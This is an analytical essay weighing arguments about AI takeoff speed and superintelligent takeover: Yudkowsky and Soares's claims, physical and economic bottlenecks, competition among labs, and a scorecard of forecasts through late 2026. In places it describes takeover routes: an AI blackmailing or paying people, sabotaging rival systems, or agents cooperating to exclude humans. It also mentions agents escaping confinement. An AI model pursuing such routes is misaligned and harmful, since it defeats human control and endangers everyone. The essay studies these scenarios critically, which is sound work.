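Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a much better mind will find a way to win, though nobody can predict how. They compare it to the chess engine Stockfish, because a human player can be sure of losing to Stockfish without being able to predict its moves (AI Frontiers, *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, 2025). *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes another of their comparisons, in which people fighting a superintelligence are like a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. The cavalry would lose to weapons its officers did not know were possible.

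In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe one technology they have in mind. Algae are microscopic solar-powered factories that can copy themselves in less than a day, and they contain ribosomes, which assemble proteins from coded instructions. So tiny self-copying factories are clearly possible. They think a good engineer could greatly improve on algae, because evolution works through small changes that each have to be useful, and builds mostly with proteins, which fold under forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. They cite a 1998 design, which nobody has built, for an artificial red blood cell that would, on paper, deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a real one of the same volume.

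They also expect a superintelligence to think very fast. A transistor can switch about a billion times a second, while a neuron fires at most about a hundred times. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?* they suppose that it takes 1,000 switches in a row to do the work of one neural signal. The machine would still be faster by a factor of

10⁹ / (10³ × 10²) = 10,000.

At that speed, a system would do about 190 years of thinking in a week. The figure is an estimate of what present chips might allow, not of how fast LLMs think.

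Yudkowsky and Soares believe an AI could win without exotic technology. It could start by paying or blackmailing people. They point to Truth_Terminal, an LLM that asked its followers on X for money to hire a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency.

The comparisons with chess and the modern army are weaker evidence than they seem. Chess players start with equal forces, but a superintelligence might start with very little, and it is unclear how much skill could make up for that. Even a perfect player with only a king and one pawn would lose to a competent amateur with a full set of pieces. The modern army beats the cavalry because it has tanks. A general in 1825 who knew how to design a tank could not have built one, because tanks depend on steelworks, oil refineries and a century of engineering.

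### Ability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known case against this step in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they complain that talk of "intelligence" confuses capability (what a system can do) with power (how much it can change the world). They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and more and more jobs to consist of directing AI.

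In a September 2025 guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they add that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them just by improving itself. For example, a program that can rewrite its own code would still need a hospital's permission to treat patients there.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect deployment to be slow. In slides on the same work, Narayanan separates inventing a method, such as the LLM, from building products on it, such as a code editor, and from the period when people adopt those products and change how they work. Faster research speeds up invention most. A hospital that buys a better diagnostic system still has to retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes.

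They also argue that some things are too unpredictable for any mind to forecast much better than people already do. The economist Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, quotes their prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Smith connects this with chaos, in which tiny measurement errors grow until they ruin a forecast. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would then extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error about a thousandfold.

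The prediction about forecasting may soon be tested. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson reports that ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots were statistically tied on questions from May to August. In spring 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points per question. The tie could mean that both sides have reached the limit of what anyone can predict, or that the bots are in the process of overtaking the professionals. If the bots are clearly ahead by the end of 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong about an example they chose themselves.

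Even if they are right about elections, power does not always depend on prediction. Engineers can build a roof without forecasting the weather a month ahead. Someone breaking into a computer network needs to find only one flaw, and software flaws are not random. The limits on forecasting are therefore a good reason to doubt that an AI could steer a whole society by subtle manipulation, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could design better machines or weapons.

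### A drug, a mirror and a molecular machine

Drug development illustrates which delays faster thinking can remove. The figures below are invented round numbers for a ten-year project, assuming that AI can do all of the thinking almost instantly.

| Step | Before | With superhuman AI | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing the molecule | 2 years | 1 week | Very little |
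| Laboratory and animal tests | 2 years | 1 year | Cells and animals grow at their own pace |
| Human trials | 5 years | 4 years | Some side effects take years to appear |
| Approval and first production | 1 year | 6 months | Officials meet, and builders equip a plant |
| Total | 10 years | about 5.5 years | |

The AI speeds up the design work about 100-fold, but the whole project less than twofold. The number of drugs could rise much more. If AI chose better candidates, so that one in two succeeded in human trials instead of one in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs. Patients would still see little benefit for the first five years.

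Some of these delays come from institutions, and a government can shorten them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) mentions that American regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because they had to give 15 days' public notice. An AI acting against people's wishes would not wait for such a meeting, but physical delays would still slow it down, as they do everyone.

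Defenders would often face more of both kinds. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and inject a vaccine.

New materials need no human trials, but making them can depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. Smith's example is the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for chipmaking machines. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Zeiss's skill lies in many small techniques spread among its employees, some of whom use them without knowing it. An AI could not work out these techniques by reasoning alone, but Smith thinks it could learn them by recording workers and machines and then trying many small changes. This approach depends more on access to a working factory than on intelligence.

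Molecular machines are a harder case, because an AI could skip both the regulators and the safety tests. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that too little is known about how such machines would behave for any designer, however clever, to design one without new experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that experiments would be necessary but expect them to take little time. In Kraus's summary of their reasons, a superintelligence would simulate what it could, learn more from existing data, build in wide margins for error, and use its first experiments to make faster laboratories.

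The disagreement is about how many rounds of experiment must be done in sequence and how long each takes. If the project needs 50 rounds of a week each, it takes about a year, even for an AI that can do 190 years' worth of thinking between results. If the first ten rounds lead to equipment that cuts each later round to a day, the total falls to 110 days. If the project needs 500 rounds, it takes about a year and a half with the same equipment.

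Hardly anyone has tried to estimate these numbers. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how good AI will get, but not about how difficult particular inventions are. It quotes Ajeya Cotra's forecast that a civilisation of superhuman AIs would probably develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within "a year or two". Epoch AI proposes choosing one technology, stating exactly what the AIs can do, and working out how long they would need to develop it. Until someone does this well, I would treat confident forecasts of nanotechnology within months, and confident denials, as guesses.

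### When the laboratories and factories speed up too

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments would hold research back, but they still think that AI would more likely than not compress a century of technological progress into a decade, starting soon after it matches human researchers. They use the same kind of growth model that economists apply to AI software, with values for the whole economy: λ is 0.75 and β is 2.4. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology then improves by

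(0.75 / 2.4) × 4% = 1.25% a year.

To make progress ten times as fast, research effort first has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It must then grow by 40% a year to keep up as ideas get harder to find. Over ten years that comes to

21.5 × 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 620.

MacAskill and Moorhouse round this up to 1,000 and multiply by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, which makes the required increase 10,000-fold. They expect AI's research capacity to grow far more than that, at least ten-billion-fold, in the decade after it matches people's.

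The margin looks enormous, but it depends on thought continuing to replace equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse's allowance for physical limits assumes an elasticity of substitution between the two of exactly 1, with thought given 70% of the weight. If the elasticity were 0.5, even unlimited thought could raise research effort by a factor of at most 3.3 (1/0.3) without more laboratories. Progress would then be at most about 2.5 times as fast (3.3^0.75). In a footnote, they consider another model, in which extra researchers increasingly have to wait for experiments that must happen one after another. Ten million times as many researchers then make progress about 13 times as fast, and they concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear.

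They reply that slow fields need not hold back the average rate of progress. Mathematics, computer science and biology done by simulation could advance quickly even if drug trials took as long as they do now. This is true, but a century of progress concentrated in such fields would give an AI much less physical power than a century of progress in every field.

Their stronger answer is that the equipment would multiply too. Human labour has always limited how much a factory can produce, since machines need people to run and repair them. If AI could control robots as dextrous as people, those robots could build more robots, power stations and chip factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls this an industrial explosion and estimates that industrial output could eventually double every few years, or even months. Epoch AI cites Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system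 that robots could double in a matter of weeks.

Robot production would grow more slowly at the start than at its peak. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots are made each year. Reaching a billion a year would take 16.6 doublings, and if costs fell as they have for solar panels, each robot would cost about 97.5% less by then. This would take nearly 17 years if production doubled annually, and just over four if it doubled every three months. Either pace would transform the world, but people would be able to see the factories being built.

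### Whether one system would pull away

A superintelligence with rivals of similar ability would have less freedom than one without. On 9 August 2025, David Sacks declared in a post, reprinted by Marginal Revolution, that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) took his main point to be that strong competing models were spreading power around. Sacks counted five big American companies at the frontier and quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan's forecast of "a balance of power between various human/AI fusions". He expected open models to offer 80 to 90% of the ability of the best models at 10 to 20% of the cost. He took the close race as evidence against a rapid takeoff, though he said the situation could change.

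The race was still close in late 2026. Claude Fable 5.2's five-point lead over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Epoch Capabilities Index equaled about two months of progress at Anthropic's recent pace, or four months at its earlier, slower pace. The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. A report by two Republican committee chairs in Congress named Airbnb and DoorDash among the American companies adopting Chinese models (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, November 2026). But the leading developers also have stronger unreleased models, so comparing public models may understate the real gaps.

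If progress accelerated, a lead of a few months would amount to more progress than it does now. Suppose the pace rises smoothly to ten times its starting level over 18 months, roughly as Chan and colleagues estimate, and two rivals follow the same path, one three months behind the leader and the other six. The table gives each gap in months of progress at the original pace.

| Months since the acceleration began | Leader's pace | Gap to a rival 3 months behind | Gap to a rival 6 months behind |
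|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 months | 6 months |
| 6 | 2.2 | 5 months | 9 months |
| 12 | 4.6 | 12 months | 19 months |
| 18 | 10 | 25 months | 42 months |

The close rival ends up more than two years behind in ability even though it never slows down relative to the leader. The clustering Sacks described therefore does not rule out a fast takeoff.

The leader's head start in time never grows, however, so it still has only three months to use its advantage before the rival reaches the same point. Three months is a long time in computer security, and Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, particularly in cyberspace. But it is too short to test a drug or build a chip factory. Yudkowsky and Soares think a lead of "mere months" could be enough to destroy every competitor, but that claim depends on molecular machines, and therefore on how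 long the experiments take. Without a fast physical route, the leader would have to use its lead to slow the others down, by sabotaging their systems or persuading a government to stop them.

Rivals could also catch up by stealing a model or copying its methods, as Hanson argued in 2008. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* notes that even *AI 2027* forecasts several competing AIs growing more capable over years, which would give people chances to catch them misbehaving. Kraus adds that billions of other highly competent AI agents could exist by the time a superintelligence appears, and they might resist it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that those agents might cooperate with one another and leave people out. If so, close competition would prevent a single winner but would not keep people in control.

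### The small economic footprint

AI had little power in late 2026, measured by its effect on the economy. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money went on imports. Adding the effect of the stock market boom brought the total to about 0.6%, roughly three months of ordinary growth. Nearly all of that came from spending on AI rather than from anything AI had produced. Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

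Smith, who thinks that AI already deserves to be called superintelligent, writes that "the world remains much the same." Surveys suggest that this is because AI use is still limited and many companies that have adopted it have gained little from it so far. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports Census Bureau figures in which a quarter of American businesses use AI, rising to more than 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 16% of employees use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

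Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow deployment fits these figures well. Someone told in 2020 that AI would soon settle century-old problems in mathematics would probably have expected a bigger effect on output by then. But the figures describe AI that people choose to buy and have to fit into their work, so we can infer little from them about an AI that could run a company or a laboratory by itself. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, grants that the effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this does not make AI like earlier technologies. Yudkowsky also predicted a small economic effect, so the figures do not count against his view.

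Robotics and manufacturing would be a better test than office work of whether AI's abilities give it power. If AI began to take new products from design to mass production in a fraction of the usual time, using factories it had largely planned and run, the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on would be shrinking. If design times collapsed but production times barely changed, AI's abilities would still be far from giving it overwhelming power.

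## How forecasts have fared and where forecasters stand

Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for something to bet on in 2021, and one of the few disagreements they found was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Christiano (2022) set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would be capable of winning gold by the end of 2025. Christiano gave that an 8% chance, and gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025.

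An experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Math Olympiad in July 2025. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the company as saying that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, as the students did, with no tools or internet. Google also reached gold, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won. OpenAI's model solved all but the last of the six problems, so Christiano's more confident prediction held.

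Yudkowsky had assigned twice the probability to a gold medal that Christiano had. Someone who trusted them equally beforehand, and had no other evidence, should therefore trust Yudkowsky about twice as much as Christiano afterwards. Without a gold medal, that person should have trusted Christiano only about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky (0.92/0.84). Christiano added that readers could reasonably change their minds less than this, since neither forecaster had thought very carefully about the question.

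The result is weak evidence about foom because the bet was mostly about dates. Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff is about crowded, profitable fields, and few people had been working on AI that proves theorems. He said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, since it would suggest that progress depended more on engineering effort than on steady scaling. But an AI system had reached silver-medal standard a year earlier, and OpenAI credited a general approach rather than one designed for a narrow task. The medal is better evidence that powerful AI could come soon, and Christiano had expected it to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

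### Surprises for both sides

Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter more than hardware, and thought the decisive project might look unimpressive until shortly before its AI began to improve very rapidly. Instead, AI has improved in public for years, at several companies at once. The industry was on course to spend perhaps $600 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2026.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago his colleagues thought it wildly implausible that an AI would explode out of a hacker's basement without warning. They said there would first be signs, such as AI agents escaping their confinement and conspiring to hack websites, and then AI solving major mathematical problems. So far they have been right about the order of events. They also said the time to panic would be when those signs appeared,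 but Aaronson complains that people now invent a new threshold whenever AI passes the old one.

Years of gradual progress are strong evidence against a small, obscure project winning the AI race, but weaker evidence against a later jump. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates Yudkowsky's defence of such a jump with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal, but when it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The second year would feel like a leap even though the growth rate hadn't changed. In making this defence, however, Yudkowsky accepts much of what Christiano says about the underlying progress and disputes only what people would notice.

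Forecasts of a stall have been less accurate. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they needed another decade of work. Two months later he wrote that agents were transforming his profession and that he had never felt so far behind. The podcaster Rob Wiblin was preparing a video on why experts had come to expect a longer wait for AGI, and it was out of date by the time he published it. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin found no sign that developers had overcome the supposed obstacles, such as the lack of continual learning. They had used more data, more computing power and more reinforcement learning, and agents had become reliable enough to be useful. The obstacles may still matter later, but they did not stop progress where many people had expected.

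Even forecasters who followed the field closely underestimated its progress. Ajeya Cotra published predictions for 2026 on 14 January. The following month, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that her software engineering predictions already seemed much too conservative.

### Todd's scorecard

Todd (2026) made the most systematic comparison, checking forecasts against 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but allowing six to 18 months for whatever they promised in six would have produced good forecasts.

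| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with checkable answers | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
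| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of his panel. On the last question, he gave only a 7% chance of success by December 2027. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted such a result in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

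"Almost everyone" may be too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%. The survey's forecasts were too low for computer use (60% against an actual 72.6%) and for Cybench, a hacking test (62% against 82%). Its forecast for 2025 was already higher than Todd's for 2026, so the size of the error depends a good deal on the forecaster.

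AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. His errors therefore came mostly from not expecting the faster trend to last, which is consistent with both a steep but continuous takeoff and a steady climb.

His errors were largest on tests with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning works best. He and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. The scorecard is strong evidence against an early stall on checkable work, but it hardly tests whether AI will acquire good judgment or physical power.

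Rapid revenue growth can also slow quickly. By Wiblin's figures, Anthropic was earning $47 billion a year in May 2026, after its revenue had grown for several months at a pace that would multiply it by 85 in a year. At that pace it would have passed $200 billion by September. Todd puts the September figure at around $65 billion, still far above the $38 billion that *AI 2027* had forecast for the largest company.

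### The AI 2027 authors revise their dates

The forecasters behind *AI 2027*, who call themselves the AI Futures Project, have published each change of mind. When the scenario came out in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion was 2028, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, and several co-authors' medians were later. By early 2026 he expected even a preliminary step to take longer than that. The step is the *automated coder*, AI so useful that a leading company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next two revisions brought the date forward again:

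| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mostly to faster growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. After using Claude Opus 4.6, he also lowered his estimate of the task length an automated coder would need to handle, from three years to about one. At four months per doubling, that second change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

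For August they added a method based on how much AI speeds up coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, subtract 1 from the speed-up, so that no help counts as zero, and assume that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a twofold speed-up at the time, a doubling time of five months, and a 20-fold speed-up for an automated coder. The remainder must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes

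log₂(19) × 5 ≈ 21 months,

and leads to May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which one reading of Anthropic's staff surveys suggests, it would take 15 months and lead to November 2027. Nobody can yet measure the doubling time well enough to choose between them.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario. They later raised this to 75%, and then to between 70% and 90%. A critic pointed out that most of the 65% came from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By the forecasters' own estimate, AI's help to researchers was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by then.

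### What the November forecasts rest on

That assessment changed abruptly on 10 November, five days after METR published its report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from it that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. METR's two central figures give the same result. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI's part is

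1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7.

This would put the acceleration five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

All the authors now think that a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They roughly define this milestone as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually every intellectual task will arrive before 2028. Lifland's change is especially large, because in August he did not expect the automated coder, a lesser achievement, until 2030. Kokotajlo wrote on X that he felt afraid, sad and angry, as 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports.

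Lifland and colleagues cite METR's report as the biggest reason for the change. The report is a narrow base for it, since Anthropic removed much of the evidence behind the 80%, and 凤凰网 notes that the public version also lacks the evidence for ruling out faster growth in training compute. Using METR's estimate for all developers (1.4) instead of the one for Anthropic lowers the speed-up from AI from 1.7 to about 1.3. If AI caused only half of Anthropic's acceleration, the speed-up is about 1.45.

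Some of their other methods don't use METR's findings, but most depend on Anthropic in another way:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulations that match METR's 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |
| Recent pace of progress in research judgment, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated, continued | Late 2027 |
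| Staff's own reports of how much AI helps them, continued | Mid-2028 |

The first row comes from the model that had given the acceleration such a low probability. Lifland and colleagues kept its settings and selected the runs that reached a speed-up of 1.7 by November, so the February date comes from rare, unusually fast simulations. When they also required those runs to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the dates became later.

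A forecaster who is this surprised should also consider that the new evidence might be wrong. Suppose someone had given the acceleration a 4% chance. Suppose too that METR would reach its conclusion 80% of the time if the acceleration were real, and 10% of the time if something else had produced the same signs. After reading the report, the probability should be

(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%.

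To get a probability above one half, the reader has to trust METR's methods more than this or decide that the starting 4% was too low. Lifland and colleagues mostly decide that 4% was too low, and they look for mistakes in their model. Mowshowitz also thinks people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing how much faster they were working. But he worries that some people are now overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

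### Who expects what

Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind was nearly as large. He recalls in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that he had argued for a year and a half that models lacked basic learning abilities. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He attributes the change largely to AI's progress in mathematics in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). He accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that AI has shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or found new fields. But AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and Patel thinks AI companies need it less than mathematicians do, because a company wants a training method that works, whether or not anyone learns new theory from it.

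Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, remains more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. But Erdil has also changed his view. He now expects AI to beat any game on Steam, the main online games shop, by the end of 2027, which would meet the video-game test he set in 2025.

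The discussion has shifted so far that Erdil, a sceptic, considered a 20-fold acceleration of AI progress in late 2026 at least as likely as superforecasters had considered a threefold one in 2025. In that year's pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, superforecasters gave an 8% chance to a threefold acceleration by 2029, and experts gave 20%. Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance to a software explosion over the next three years, by which he means something like ten years of progress in six months.

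In August and September 2025, interviewers spoke to 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities. Twenty named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers broadly agreed that AI agents would progress from assisting with AI development to doing it independently, but they disagreed about what would follow. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems to themselves.

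| Forecaster | Date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2025 | AI progress becomes three times as fast by 2029 | 8% |
| Experts in the same study | 2025 | AI progress becomes three times as fast by 2029 | 20% |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Likely |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks before 2028 | 35–65% |
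| Patel | 13 November 2026 | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | 13 November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Mowshowitz | 18 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year, without a slowdown | About 1 in 3 |
| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Explosion to AI better than any human expert before 2029 | About 20% |
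| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Several of these forecasts disagree less than they appear to. Christiano's one in three is for a stronger system than Lifland and colleagues' 35% to 65%, one that people could hardly hope to control, so one person could hold both views. Erdil's 2040 likewise refers to full automation, and is compatible with a fair chance of superhuman experts before 2029. Mowshowitz notes that people also use "timelines" for the dates when AI first affects the physical world, when human decisions stop mattering, and when everyone is dead.

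The phrase "intelligence explosion" causes similar trouble. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time. Someone using that definition could agree with everything Kokotajlo predicts and still deny that there will be an explosion. They also distinguish the point when AI could do all the research from the point when companies let it, which may come later if law or caution keeps people involved. Several of the forecasts with the earliest dates assume no deliberate slowdown, so a pause would not prove them wrong.

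Kokotajlo and Erdil have a real disagreement, because they give different probabilities for the same event by the same date. The difference comes mostly from their views on how strongly better AI will speed up research when chips and data stay roughly fixed. Yet they agreed that the gap between 20% and just over 50% is not huge, and that either figure is high enough to require a plan.
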